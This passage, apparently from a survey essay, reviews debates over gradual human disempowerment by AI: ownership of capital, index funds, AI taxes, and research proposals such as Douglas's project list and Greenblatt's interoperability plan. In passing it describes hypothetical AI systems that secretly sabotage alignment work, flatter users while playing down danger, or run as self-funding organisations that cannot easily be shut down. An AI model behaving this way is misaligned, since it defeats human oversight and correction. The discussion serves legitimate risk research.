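Duvenaud also said he had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies, including founders, to describe a good future after AGI in detail, and that almost none had thought about it as much as Greenblatt had. Greenblatt agreed, and said the companies didn't really have plans. His proposals therefore describe what people could do with aligned AI, and are weak evidence of what companies intend to do.

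### Can an obedient system make its users wiser?

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, was unsure which side was right. He was drawn to the optimistic argument that people who dislike where things are going can ask their AI systems what to do about it. But he also proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that only tries to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack.

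People want incompatible things. A minister may want her country to keep control of its AI systems but also want to avoid a fight with her party this year. An AI adviser can make either aim seem more important by choosing which consequences to emphasise. If it helps her avoid the fight, it has followed one of her preferences, even if she regrets the result ten years later. Byrnes therefore argued that a user ending up unhappy or dead does not prove that the AI system was misaligned.

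Developers could build systems that give more weight to what people would want after careful reflection. Byrnes thought this might be good, but it would depend on developers being wise enough to choose such a design and sell it to customers who might prefer something more agreeable. The system would also be changing its users' minds on purpose, which makes it harder to say that the users are in control.

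Kulveit also worried that if an AI system works out what a person's contradictory values imply, it could reach almost any conclusion, including a terrible one. He added that existing systems already seemed to do a lot of this, sometimes with surprisingly sane results, so people might be lucky.

Another participant used Christiano's assumption to defend the optimistic view, arguing that people who follow good advice will keep their influence even if those who ignore it lose theirs. If only 1% of humanity listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold. That loss would be huge, but it would happen only once, and the people who listened could help others do better.

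This defence works for wealth, because one person can invest sensibly while a neighbour doesn't. It works much less well when almost everyone must take part. If half of the relevant leaders let their AI advisers negotiate a treaty on human oversight and the other half refuse, the race continues for everyone. Commenters also gave a domestic example, in which half of a government's officials ask their AI systems how to allow testing early in a pandemic, while the other half ask how to follow the existing rules and avoid embarrassment. Testing could then stay illegal even though every system did what its user asked.

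Loyal systems might also lack the necessary skill. One commenter suggested that companies would train AI for profitable tasks and could leave it much worse at understanding slow changes in institutions, since there are few examples to learn from. A system could then be superhuman at engineering but no better than people at recognising gradual disempowerment. In the 2021 discussion, someone described leaders who trust an AI system with military decisions because it has done well at everything else, even though it is bad at bargaining with an enemy. Shulman replied that a system powerful enough to be given that authority should be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of war. He may be right, but leaders would still have to ask for the forecasts and take them seriously.

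### Kulveit and the question of whom AI serves

Jan Kulveit thought Greenblatt had misunderstood how power works even without AI. Prime ministers and chief executives, he wrote, direct their institutions but also serve the institutions' need to grow or stay in power, respond to pressure from all sides and try to avoid flagrantly harming their citizens or shareholders. In return they get money, status and some of the power. Kulveit thought most of this bargaining was subconscious, so a leader could sincerely believe in decisions that mainly benefited the institution.

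He expected AI systems to be aligned to these institutions, because companies and governments build and deploy most of them. If institutions are less aligned with people than they appear, perfectly obedient AI could help them become more powerful at people's expense. The institutions might also keep power for longer than any human does. He gave the same answer to the proposal that "we" would ask AI for advice, and asked who "we" were.

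Kulveit jokingly imagined someone asking a helpful AI system whether society is on a path to gradual disempowerment. The system says that it is, and that avoiding this would take massive government reform. It then explains that it can't help destabilise the government, because this would be illegal and its overseers are aligned with the government, and offers mental health advice instead. The example shows that honest advice may be of little use if the adviser works for someone else.

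He developed the point in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (Kulveit, 2025), posted on 2 February, days after the paper. Some alignment researchers had told him that either aligned AI would solve the problem or humanity was doomed anyway. Kulveit replied that the most capable systems would probably be built by powerful companies or governments, not run by individuals in their garages as personal representatives. By then, weaker AI would already have spent years reducing those institutions' need for people. Assuming that each person will command such a system therefore presupposes that individuals have already gained a great deal of power from states and corporations.

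The post's "shell game" is a pattern Kulveit had noticed in about a year and a half of conversations. When he said that automation could take away people's economic power, others replied that the state would redistribute the money. When he said the state might stop needing its citizens, they appealed to culture and democratic institutions, and when he questioned those, they went back to the economy or the government. Each answer was reasonable, but it relied on another system that was also coming to need people less.

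This criticism applies only partly to Greenblatt's argument. He appealed mainly to powerful people's self-interest, which operates in both companies and governments. But he also relied on courts to enforce shareholders' rights and to deal with organisations that misbehave, which requires a state that is still accountable to some humans.

Kulveit also described a "flinch", in which intelligent people followed the argument for a while and then turned to a more familiar risk or a technical detail of the economics. He thought the top comment under the paper's announcement was a mild example. He suggested that incentives played a part, since AI companies had plans for the technical risks but little influence over the economy, researchers had built careers on existing ideas about AI risk, and probably fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously. He found the same gap in *Machines of Loving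 Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which covers curing diseases in detail but has little on how people will fare once the current economic system no longer makes sense.

These observations may explain why some people avoided the argument, but they aren't evidence that the argument is right. Kulveit called his account subjective and ended by saying he didn't know what was really going on. One alignment researcher replied with a simpler explanation of his own reaction. He couldn't refute the concern, but he noticed that he wanted to dismiss it because he had no idea what to do about it, whereas he had many ideas for technical alignment and his work there was going well. Another commenter objected that people do sometimes consider the consequences and act against local incentives, which is a fair point against any account that explains everything by incentives.

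Greenblatt could accept much of Kulveit's description of institutions. He already expected some people to be deluded, and some to use AI to delude others. But he couldn't believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for any advice until their own organisations had deceived them. A prime minister may serve the state in most things and still refuse to give up her power to dismiss its officials. Kulveit would presumably reply that she never gets one clear document to refuse, because the change comes through many small decisions that each seem sensible. Her adviser would then have to recognise the pattern and be willing to tell her.

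### Where the disagreement remains

The dispute is over the narrow question of whether *every* human could lose power while AI systems remained aligned. Greenblatt didn't claim that ordinary people would keep their influence. Kulveit accepted that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control doesn't happen first, and Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likewise regards it as a problem that remains if the world survives the other threats.

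Whether aligned AI systems would be enough depends partly on how burdensome it is for people to coordinate. If people can keep control by each looking after their own interests, as Greenblatt believes, it hardly matters whether they can agree on anything. If keeping control imposes a recurring burden, they need an agreement to share it, and Duvenaud's question about how large that burden is becomes decisive. Nobody in the exchange measured it. It would probably differ between a company that wants people to approve every transaction and one that only wants its shareholders to be able to replace the system once a year.

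The other question is whom AI systems are aligned to. When a bank gives its customers an AI assistant, the bank writes the instructions, and a customer who asks how to pay the bank less may get a less helpful answer than an independent adviser would give. Kulveit doubted that current systems were aligned to individual people, and said that nobody seriously aimed for it. "Nobody" is too strong, because Drago and Laine's company was set up to do that. But Greenblatt's proposed solution, good AI representation for individuals, would require such systems to be common and about as capable as the ones that companies and governments use. He said that if good representation was unlikely, this would be a crux for him.

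## Is it a separate risk, and can it wait?

Some critics accept much of what Kulveit and colleagues wrote about competition but doubt that it describes a separate risk. They expect a world without human labour to go wrong in a more familiar way, with power going either to misaligned AI systems or to a small group of people whom the AI systems obey. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a useful way to think about misalignment and power concentration, and researchers could leave much of the work on it until later.

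*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this case at length. Its author appears to be Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to stage coups. The author described the piece as rough notes from a couple of days spent on the paper.

### A lens or a risk of its own

Davidson thought there were coherent stories in which all humans lose power without misalignment playing a crucial part, but none he had heard seemed as plausible as an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup. He guessed that humans losing power this way was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

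This guess isn't based on a calculation. Even if it is right, the risk isn't negligible. Someone who put the chance of the more familiar catastrophes at 20% would have to put this one at 2%, which is high for something that might be permanent. One of the January paper's authors similarly objected that a risk only has to be plausible enough to deserve attention, not as plausible as other risks. Davidson agreed that he had applied a stricter standard and edited the post to qualify his claim.

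A long comment under the paper's announcement, apparently by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, had already raised similar doubts. Roger thought it would probably remain true that developers who wanted to could stop their AI systems from lying outrageously or tampering with measurements, that no powerful society would give AI systems strong property rights before it was fairly confident they shared human values, and that countries would not end up in a conflict where risking humanity's destruction looked like a good idea.

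Roger argued that while these conditions held, owners would know what their AI systems were doing and could put them to other uses. He wasn't sure the conditions would hold, and put the chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%. But he thought that losing any of the three would be disastrous in far more scenarios than those in the paper, so it might be better to work on the conditions directly.

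He also asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and no human came out on top. He wanted to know how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. And if everyone were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods, he asked, what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end it?

One of the paper's authors replied that he mostly agreed with the three conditions but didn't think they were enough. Companies can do great harm through ruthless optimisation without telling an outright lie. AI systems could make most of the important decisions without having any legal rights. And a chief executive who notices that her company is doing something harmful to keep up with its rivals can't stop every company from doing it by closing a department. He added that he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he believed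 it makes a takeover more likely, which is close to what the critics mean by a lens.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "alignment". Under one definition, an aligned system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Kulveit told Davidson that, in this sense, convincing versions of the threat need neither misalignment nor a human elite. He accepted that they do need misalignment if alignment means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. Suppose a welfare agency's AI system makes claims slightly harder to file each year, and its developer approves every change. The system could count as aligned under the first definition but would fail the second. The choice of definition makes no difference to the claimants, but it affects whether technical researchers think the problem is already theirs.

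### Do owners keep their share?

The economic part of the dispute is more substantial. Davidson wrote that wages may disappear, but that under present law humans will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If they do earn wages, companies can keep making more AI workers until those wages fall to roughly the cost of running them. If the wages somehow stayed high, governments could tax away more than half and give the money to people. Davidson expected a few people to own far more than everyone else, but he did not expect AI systems to own everything. He also saw no reason for competition to transfer property to AI, because an owner can keep the profits while leaving the decisions to a loyal system, as Greenblatt had also argued.

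Kulveit's reply relied on an earlier essay by Beren Millidge, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024), which compared human owners of capital to the landed aristocracy. At the start of the industrial revolution, aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocrats had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

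Beren thought this happened partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and industrialists who had started with one mine or a small loan could reinvest until they overtook the landowners. Landlords also knew too little about factories to predict what one built on their land would earn, so its owner kept more of the profit than a farmer could. With a field, they could predict the yield and set a rent that took nearly everything the tenant produced beyond his own needs. Human investors might understand AI-run firms as poorly as the landlords understood factories.

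To see how quickly a share can shrink, suppose that people's holdings grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 30%. After 20 years, the fraction of their original share that they still have is

(1.05 / 1.30)²⁰ ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4%. They would not be poor, because their holdings would be worth 2.7 times as much as before. But the economy would be 190 times larger.

The example assumes that people keep their money in assets that grow slowly for 20 years while much better investments are available. An index fund, which buys a small piece of every company in a market, is meant to prevent exactly this mistake. If a fund covered the whole economy, including every new firm from its first day, its holdings would grow about as fast as the economy and its investors' share wouldn't change. The result depends on how close real funds come to this:

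| Annual growth of people's holdings (invented figures) | Size after 20 years, compared with the start | Fraction of original share left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 times | 1.4% |
| 20% | 38 times | 20% |
| 28% | 139 times | 73% |
| 30%, the same as the economy | 190 times | 100% |

People also have to spend money to live. Even with a perfect fund, if they spent 2% of it every year, they would have about 67% of their original share left after 20 years.

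Real index funds leave out much of the fastest growth. Beren pointed out that nobody can buy a piece of every start-up, even within Silicon Valley, and that the most successful young firms often need little outside money. Davidson answered that AI systems would invest for people, as venture capitalists do for their clients today. Another participant replied that even with good advice, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy into OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Trammell made the same point in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, noting that the sultan of Oman could buy shares in xAI while American workers couldn't hold them directly in their retirement accounts.

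These barriers are a problem for ordinary savers, but they don't explain how AI would come to own anything. One commenter observed that the same laws would shut out AI systems at least as firmly as people. Davidson concluded that the barriers favoured whichever humans could invest legally. Trammell also worried about inequality among people. He thought that if AI made the world more stable and the rich didn't become far more generous, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

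Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* summarises another essayist's argument that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. Inequality would then stay at its level when AI took over the work. That forecast is less severe than Trammell's, and it also leaves humans owning the capital.

The aristocrats lost their position to industrialists, who had a legal right to own factories. The calculation above likewise shows only that one group of owners falls behind. It doesn't show who gets ahead. Beren's argument depends on AI systems that can earn and keep money for themselves. He admitted that there was relatively little economic incentive to build them, but expected them to appear through mistakes, hostile people, or firms slowly giving AI more autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*,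 asked why anyone should presume that people will keep most of the capital. He had already argued that many people would deliberately make their AI systems independent.

### A leak and a tax

If AI systems can keep money, human owners can lose their position without making a large mistake. Beren imagined owners losing 1% of value to AI newcomers in each round of investment, which would leave them with half of what they started with after 69 rounds. He thought the newcomers' share would be much larger than 1%, since established owners probably captured less than half of the value in the industrial revolution and the present economy. If people kept only half in each round, they would have about 3% left after five rounds. Faster growth would also make the rounds shorter.

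In this model money only ever moves from people to AI. Davidson's proposal to tax AI income would move some of it back. Suppose that in each round 1% of people's wealth leaks to AI systems, and the government takes 5% of the AI systems' wealth and returns it to people. If *h* is the human share of all wealth, it stops changing when

0.01*h* = 0.05(1 − *h*),

which gives *h* ≈ 83%. If the leak were 50%, the same tax would leave people with only about 9%. A modest tax could therefore deal with a slow leak, while a fast one would require a government willing to confiscate a large part of the economy again and again. Mowshowitz also wondered how anyone would separate AI income from human income once most people were acting on AI advice.

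Kulveit replied with the paper's point about shifting the burden, saying that the state has to enforce both taxes and property rights. Davidson asked why this would be worse than today, when property already depends completely on the state. Another participant answered for Kulveit that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry.

To reduce this dependence, Davidson suggested that the government use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. Nobody would then have to persuade parliament to renew a payment every year. People would still depend on the courts to protect what they owned, but a government may find it harder to seize millions of private accounts than to let a benefit shrink. The idea falls short of a solution because the government has to start the scheme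 while it still has a reason to care about its citizens.

### How would rulers lose control?

Davidson found it hard to see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power. Like Greenblatt and Shulman, he thought these leaders could get honest AI advice and were few enough to negotiate with one another. They would also have repeated dealings, so anyone who cheated could expect retaliation. He suggested that, in the worst case, they could sit in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then come out and control whatever those systems had won.

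One of the January paper's authors thought it was easy to imagine a leader agreeing to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting her AI system do as it pleased. Each leader who made this bargain would gain a short-term advantage, which would pressure the others to do the same. The author added that even when everyone gains from cooperation, they still have to divide the gains, and there is often no obviously correct way to do it.

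Kulveit returned to whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the state as an institution, officials would only rubber-stamp its decisions. If they served the president personally, the country would be moving from a republic to a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. The second outcome is power concentration, so it supports Davidson's view rather than Kulveit's.

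Kulveit's historical example was HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a say in the taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how taxes are set or spent. AI systems might similarly collect income in the name of human owners. A commenter objected that British kings hadn't lost their power so quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with these examples in mind. The closest AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which looks more like the standard takeover story.

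The same commenter thought culture had also played a part, because most of the best writers were commoners and some aristocrats came to believe them. This is closer to what the January paper describes. Davidson had argued that people with money would still decide what culture gets made, and that people would avoid habits that visibly harmed those who had them. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He said that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money can influence what Elon Musk thinks.

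But the scarcity of wit may have mattered. In the commenter's account, the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as funny. If AI made good writing almost free, defenders of human control might need only 1% of the content budget to be as entertaining as their opponents, and readers could then choose the message they preferred. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI will drown out human interests by volume, but it is less helpful if the most engaging message also persuades people to give up control.

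### The trouble with half-aligned AI

Davidson found the idea of gradual disempowerment most distinctive when AI systems don't seek power but never quite represent their users' interests either. If AI is badly misaligned, a takeover is the obvious danger, and if it is very well aligned, he didn't think gradual disempowerment would happen.

He doubted that this middle state would last. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and in that time companies could put millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. If the systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation could help align the next one better. If they made no progress because they were secretly sabotaging the work, people would be facing a takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

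Davidson then tried to argue against himself. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that are useful but spend much of their effort on their own worthless goals. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and they adopt ideologies that justify their choices. Eventually, people can compete only by using AI systems that divert more than 99% of their output to the systems' own goals. The blocs can't agree to stop, because each would have to let a rival's AI inspect its systems and fears that the AI would pass on its secrets.

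In this story, alignment research doesn't rescue people, because few customers want it and the problem gets harder as the systems become more capable. Davidson found the threat coherent but thought such a large cultural change was unlikely. Culture often changes radically when an older generation dies, and he expected the older generation in this world to stay alive.

He also considered a scenario in which people know how to align AI but don't do it. Companies stop offering systems that are truthful about certain topics because the answers make the companies look bad, and then persuade themselves that nothing is missing. The few people who still want the truth own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose the vote on how to use the resources of space. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't rate the threat highly. He reasoned that AI systems would have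 to be truthful wherever customers could check, and that this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also want honest answers for their own use.

These stories partly provide the caricature that Roger had asked for, even though a sceptic wrote them. They depend on people deceiving themselves for a long time despite good evidence, so how plausible they seem depends more on one's view of human nature than on one's view of AI.

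### Would it be bad to hand over decisions?

Davidson thought the January paper treated handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. He thought people were often selfish and incompetent, and compared leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. A well-aligned system might get people more of what they want, which would give them more of the kind of control he cared about. He thought keeping control could be a grave mistake once there was strong evidence that AI was deeply aligned.

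Beren did not object to AI agents that automate a business process or organise an event, but he wanted humans to keep a monopoly on pursuing long-term goals. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* shared Barnett's doubt that peaceful disempowerment would be bad, and suggested that it seems bad mainly to people with a strong loyalty to the human species.

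Letting someone make a decision is different from giving up the ability to replace them. A patient lets a surgeon decide how to operate but can choose another surgeon next time. Davidson's argument is strong for this kind of delegation but weaker for a permanent transfer, because the evidence of alignment then has to be good enough the first time, and Krueger had given reasons to expect such evidence to remain hard to obtain.

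Davidson and the paper's authors were closer on this than their summaries suggest. One author said his greatest fear was that the idea of handing AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, would win, not that people would fail to get a basic income. Davidson agreed that ordinary competition would encourage this, and that society should perhaps demand more of an AI system than never seeking power.

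### Can people wait and see?

By the time an AI takeover or a coup is visible, it may be too late to respond, and somebody powerful will be fighting the response. Davidson argued that people can respond to a slow problem after it begins, because they will understand it better by then, they can use AI to help, and if everyone is losing, everyone has a strong reason to fix it. He concluded that researchers could postpone much of the work.

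Gradual disempowerment could still happen quickly. Mowshowitz cited an estimate that the process could take five to ten years, and thought people could lose any realistic way out even sooner. He also quoted Davidad, an AI safety researcher who expected human extinction in 10 to 20 years but thought people could irrecoverably lose control within one to five, through economic competition or psychological dependence. If he was right about both, people might live comfortably for years after the last chance to change course. Beren expected the transition to take decades or even centuries, because power plants and other infrastructure take time to build. His forecast leaves more time for Davidson's approach, although he shared the paper's concern about the outcome.

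Being able to switch the systems off may not be enough either. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) treats a permanent loss of human influence as possible even then. Like the regulator in the trading example, an institution that has lost skills could still depend on a system it is free to turn off.

In a paper otherwise critical of the gradual scenarios, Jedlička gives some historical reasons to be cautious about waiting. Early choices can be hard to undo even when they aren't the best ones. Britain settled a dispute over railway track width by law in 1846, and one company's choice can become everybody's infrastructure in much the same way. People understood the most serious danger of fossil fuels only after they had built their economies around them.

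Davidson's point about incentives also has a weakness, because people would have the strongest reason to act when they had lost almost everything and had the least power to do so. His argument works much better for the middle of the process, when many people are worse off and governments still need their support. It is a good reason to postpone detailed solutions, which would probably be wrong anyway, but not to postpone learning to recognise the problem.

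### If takeover comes first

Researchers who expect a fast takeover have a simpler reason not to prioritise a slow loss of influence. They think there won't be time for it. One forum commenter made this argument about a story of economic disempowerment. He didn't expect the events it described to begin more than a few months before someone built a superintelligence, which would have no reason to let them continue. He still thought the story was useful because it showed that people could lose their economic power in a way they couldn't stop.

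Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people who expect a fast takeover, don't appear to have published a detailed reply to the January paper. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, don't seem to have published one as a group either. It would be wrong to assume that either group shares this view. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, did write the Astral Codex Ten essay about wealth after a technological singularity, but it is about inequality among humans who have survived, not whether they would keep control.

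The commenter's argument depends on its forecast about speed. If AI systems took over most office work several years before anyone built a superintelligence, institutions would have time to become dependent on them. That dependence might make a later takeover easier, as one of the paper's authors had suggested. Someone who expects a takeover could therefore care about gradual disempowerment as a cause of it, even without believing that the slow process would ever finish.

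### Would people go along with it?

Davidson and Roger mostly asked whether people in power would lose that power. In an August 2026 paper, Jedlička asks what everyone else would be doing in the meantime. Besides the missing resistance discussed earlier, he thinks gradual scenarios include too little about how people interpret a new technology. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it had been sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may act on that expectation long before it comes true.

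Jedlička calls one possible result a *social singularity*, the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to change how institutions develop, use or govern AI. It might come before superhuman AI does, and might even prevent superhuman AI from arriving. Predicting disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

In Jedlička's account, employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others who depend on the industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by people who had lost work or autonomy. Personal attachment might deepen the split. He cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Some people who grow up with such machines may defend them, while others may resent being looked after and rebel.

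Jedlička finds *AI 2027* more realistic in one respect, because it shows countries developing AI at different speeds and coming into conflict over it. This supports his claim that the future will branch, but it doesn't make people safer. A country in conflict with its rivals may be less willing to slow down, and he accepts that a government could defeat a revolt and strengthen the existing order for decades.

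Jedlička acknowledges that he doesn't specify the conditions under which each of his mechanisms would prevail, so his paper can't show that resistance is more likely than disempowerment. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out with little warning.

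## What research did its proponents and critics propose?

In a January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues proposed four kinds of remedy: measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of people, and aligning whole societies. Over the next year and a half, several of them and one of their main critics turned parts of these proposals into research projects. They disagreed most about whether it was worth trying to keep human work valuable for longer.

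### The paper's four kinds of remedy

One of the paper's more concrete proposals is to measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares that go to labour and capital. A law firm might earn $10 million a year, pay $7 million in wages and keep $3 million as profit. If it then bought AI systems for $1 million a year and cut wages to $2 million, its profit would rise to $7 million on the same revenue. Existing statistics would show income moving from workers to owners, but not that software now does much of the legal work. To show that, a statistician would have to decide how much of the profit came from the AI systems and how much from the firm's reputation. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that people often have no outside standard for judging how well a society serves its members.

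Governments could limit AI by requiring human approval for critical decisions, or by taxing AI revenue and subsidising human work in important sectors. For example, a law might require a human loan officer to approve every mortgage. A bank will probably comply if this costs it a few dollars per customer. But if complying means losing half its customers to a lender that decides in seconds, the bank has good reason to hire one officer to approve every application without reviewing it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that countries with strict limits may fall behind others. They therefore expect limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps" while people look for something more robust.

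Kulveit and colleagues' proposals for strengthening human influence include faster and more representative democratic processes. A government could, for instance, let citizens vote by phone on major decisions every month. But if voters get most of their news and advice from AI systems, monthly votes would pass those systems' influence on to the government more quickly. For a similar reason, Kulveit and colleagues are unsure that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run. It would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

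Aligning whole societies is the least developed remedy. The paper calls for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems. This research could draw on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a compelling picture of such a civilisation, so researchers don't yet know what would count as success.

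### Douglas's list of projects

Many readers of the paper were interested in solutions, so in May 2025 Raymond Douglas, one of its authors, published a long list of projects, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. He offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received, and later noted that seven had arrived.

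Some of the projects need only careful thought. One is to work out how gradual disempowerment would interact with other dangers, since a remedy for one can make another worse. Douglas guessed that moving AI development into a single national laboratory would reduce racing, and with it the risk of misalignment, but could make a coup easier and leave citizens weaker relative to the state. Another is to determine whether competition is the whole problem, as some readers had assumed. Officials in a world government strong enough to regulate all competition between companies and countries might still flatter their superiors, form factions and buy votes, so the government could drift away from its citizens' interests even without an outside rival. Douglas also asked for the best version of each common objection, including the one in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people will have plenty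 of reason to fix the problem when it comes.

Other projects need evidence from history or economics. Douglas noticed that many existing models take property rights for granted, although some critics of the paper rely on those rights to argue that people will stay influential. He suggested asking when such rights have broken down, why they are so stable now, and what it would mean for AI systems to hold them in law or in practice. A reader could start with a model in which owners are certain to keep their property, and add a yearly chance that they lose it for good. If that chance is 1%, owners have a 61% chance of still holding their property after 50 years, compared with 8% if it is 5%. Researchers could then study what raises the yearly chance of loss. Douglas's historical cases are a good place to start, and include the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy and company rule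 in India, where a trading firm acquired the powers of a state.

Douglas most wished he could work on indicators of disempowerment, though he admitted he was making no effort to do so. A researcher would choose something that might reveal a loss of human influence, find a way to measure it, forecast how it will change, and work out what a government should do if the forecast comes true. The January paper suggests measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. A student could test this by giving volunteers a few pages of the tax code from 1990 and from today and asking what a particular family owes. If volunteers do much worse with today's code unless an AI system helps them, the law has become harder for people to use on their own.

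The student would also need to ask how a government might cheat, since officials who know that researchers count pages can shorten the law and move the details into guidance that only software reads. Douglas worried about this kind of gaming and noted that governments may themselves gain from reducing human influence. He thought red tape would basically fail to prevent gradual disempowerment in the long term but was crucial in the short term, so people needed to know which rules were both useful and feasible.

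The technical projects include simulating societies with AI agents. Researchers can already run hundreds of agents at once, and Douglas wanted to know how ideas spread among them and whether they can escape a bad situation that no single agent can fix. A simple experiment might use a bakery that sells out every morning. The agents queue from four o'clock because anyone who arrives at eight gets nothing, although they would all be better off if everyone arrived at eight. The researcher lets them talk, counts how often they agree on a later start and keep to it, and then replaces a tenth of them with a more capable model to see which agents get bread. David Duvenaud, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, called simulations of this kind "ridiculously oversimplified" but thought they would help explain what makes institutions stable. Researchers would also find it hard to tell whether the agents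 are solving the problem or repeating what their training data says about queues.

Douglas expected his hardest project to be a formal theory of agents made up of other agents, as a company is made up of employees. A democracy shapes what its citizens want while they try to steer it, and it works partly because they want a constitution and courts. He hoped such a theory could explain, for instance, why the American constitution doesn't lead to the centralisation of power. His best guess was that people would have to wait for early, aligned AGI systems to solve this, but he saw no harm in trying before then.

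Douglas was working out which AI tools to build early, such as systems that mediate disputes or let someone prove a fact without revealing the secrets behind it. Two countries could use the second kind to show each other that they were keeping a treaty. Duvenaud also favoured better tools for coordination, but warned that AI systems would use them more easily than people would. Someone might use such tools to set up an AI organisation that pays for its own computers and can't easily be shut down.

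The comments focused on *complementarity*, Douglas's proposal to build AI that works with people instead of replacing them. He wanted tests that score a person and an AI system working together, so that developers would have a reason to improve the pair. On such a test, a system working with a doctor would do better by asking the doctor a good question than by guessing. One commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, didn't see how this would help. He thought full automation would soon arrive anyway, and that making AI more useful to people would attract more investment in AI generally. Another commenter thought the incentives were against complementarity, because automating 90% of a job captures almost none of the value of automating all of it.

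Douglas replied that the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone is a crucial time for getting useful things done, so lengthening it is valuable. He also suspected that developers were building fully independent agents partly because these are an easy target rather than the best one. But he acknowledged that better tools might increase the demand for AI, and said he wasn't claiming this was the most important work available.

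### Greenblatt's interoperability proposal

At the end of May, Greenblatt (2025) suggested different priorities in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. He spent about an hour and a half on the post, which was meant for people who disagreed with his view that misalignment was the more important danger.

His first proposal was mandatory interoperability, under which a law or an industry norm would make AI companies let outsiders retrain their models in depth. The companies would not have to publish the *weights*, which are the numbers that determine what a model does. For a tenants' association that wants an adviser on the tenant's side, it might work like this:

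1. The association hires a specialist firm, which collects examples of good and bad advice and writes a rule for scoring the model's answers.
2. The firm sends these to the computers that hold the model. The computers run the model on each example, measure how far its answer falls short, and calculate how changing each weight would improve the score.
3. The computers apply the changes to a separate copy of the model. The firm can also add detectors that read the copy's internal activity, perhaps for signs that it is favouring landlords.
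4. Tenants use the adapted copy and pay for it. If it serves them badly, they can switch to another firm's version of the same model.

A developer could tamper with the training in the second and third steps. Greenblatt therefore wanted outsiders to inspect the system. A more robust option was for developers to give their weights to several secure third parties, which would do the retraining. He compared the arrangement to Chromium, the shared software that several competing web browsers are built on, and to telecoms rules that separate the network from the services on it.

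Greenblatt thought it would be hard to make companies publish the weights of their most capable models, and that publishing them would be very dangerous because people could use the models to develop biological weapons, among other things. Under his proposal, developers could keep some protection against such misuse and still earn roughly as much as before, so they would have less reason to resist. But a developer with the power to ban specialist firms for misuse could define it broadly enough to ban one for winning too many cases against the developer's best customers. Greenblatt required, at a minimum, that the rules and the process for banning users be transparent.

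He combined this with AI representatives for individuals, which he had already defended in the exchange about aligned AI, and with more public awareness of what AI can do. Frequent releases would help with both by narrowing the gap between the systems people can use and the better ones inside the companies.

He preferred these measures to helping people compete with AI for longer. Companies already have huge incentives to make workers who use AI more productive, so extra effort adds little. That effort might not even keep people useful for longer, because it could also speed up AI development. A representative, by contrast, would still be useful to someone without a job.

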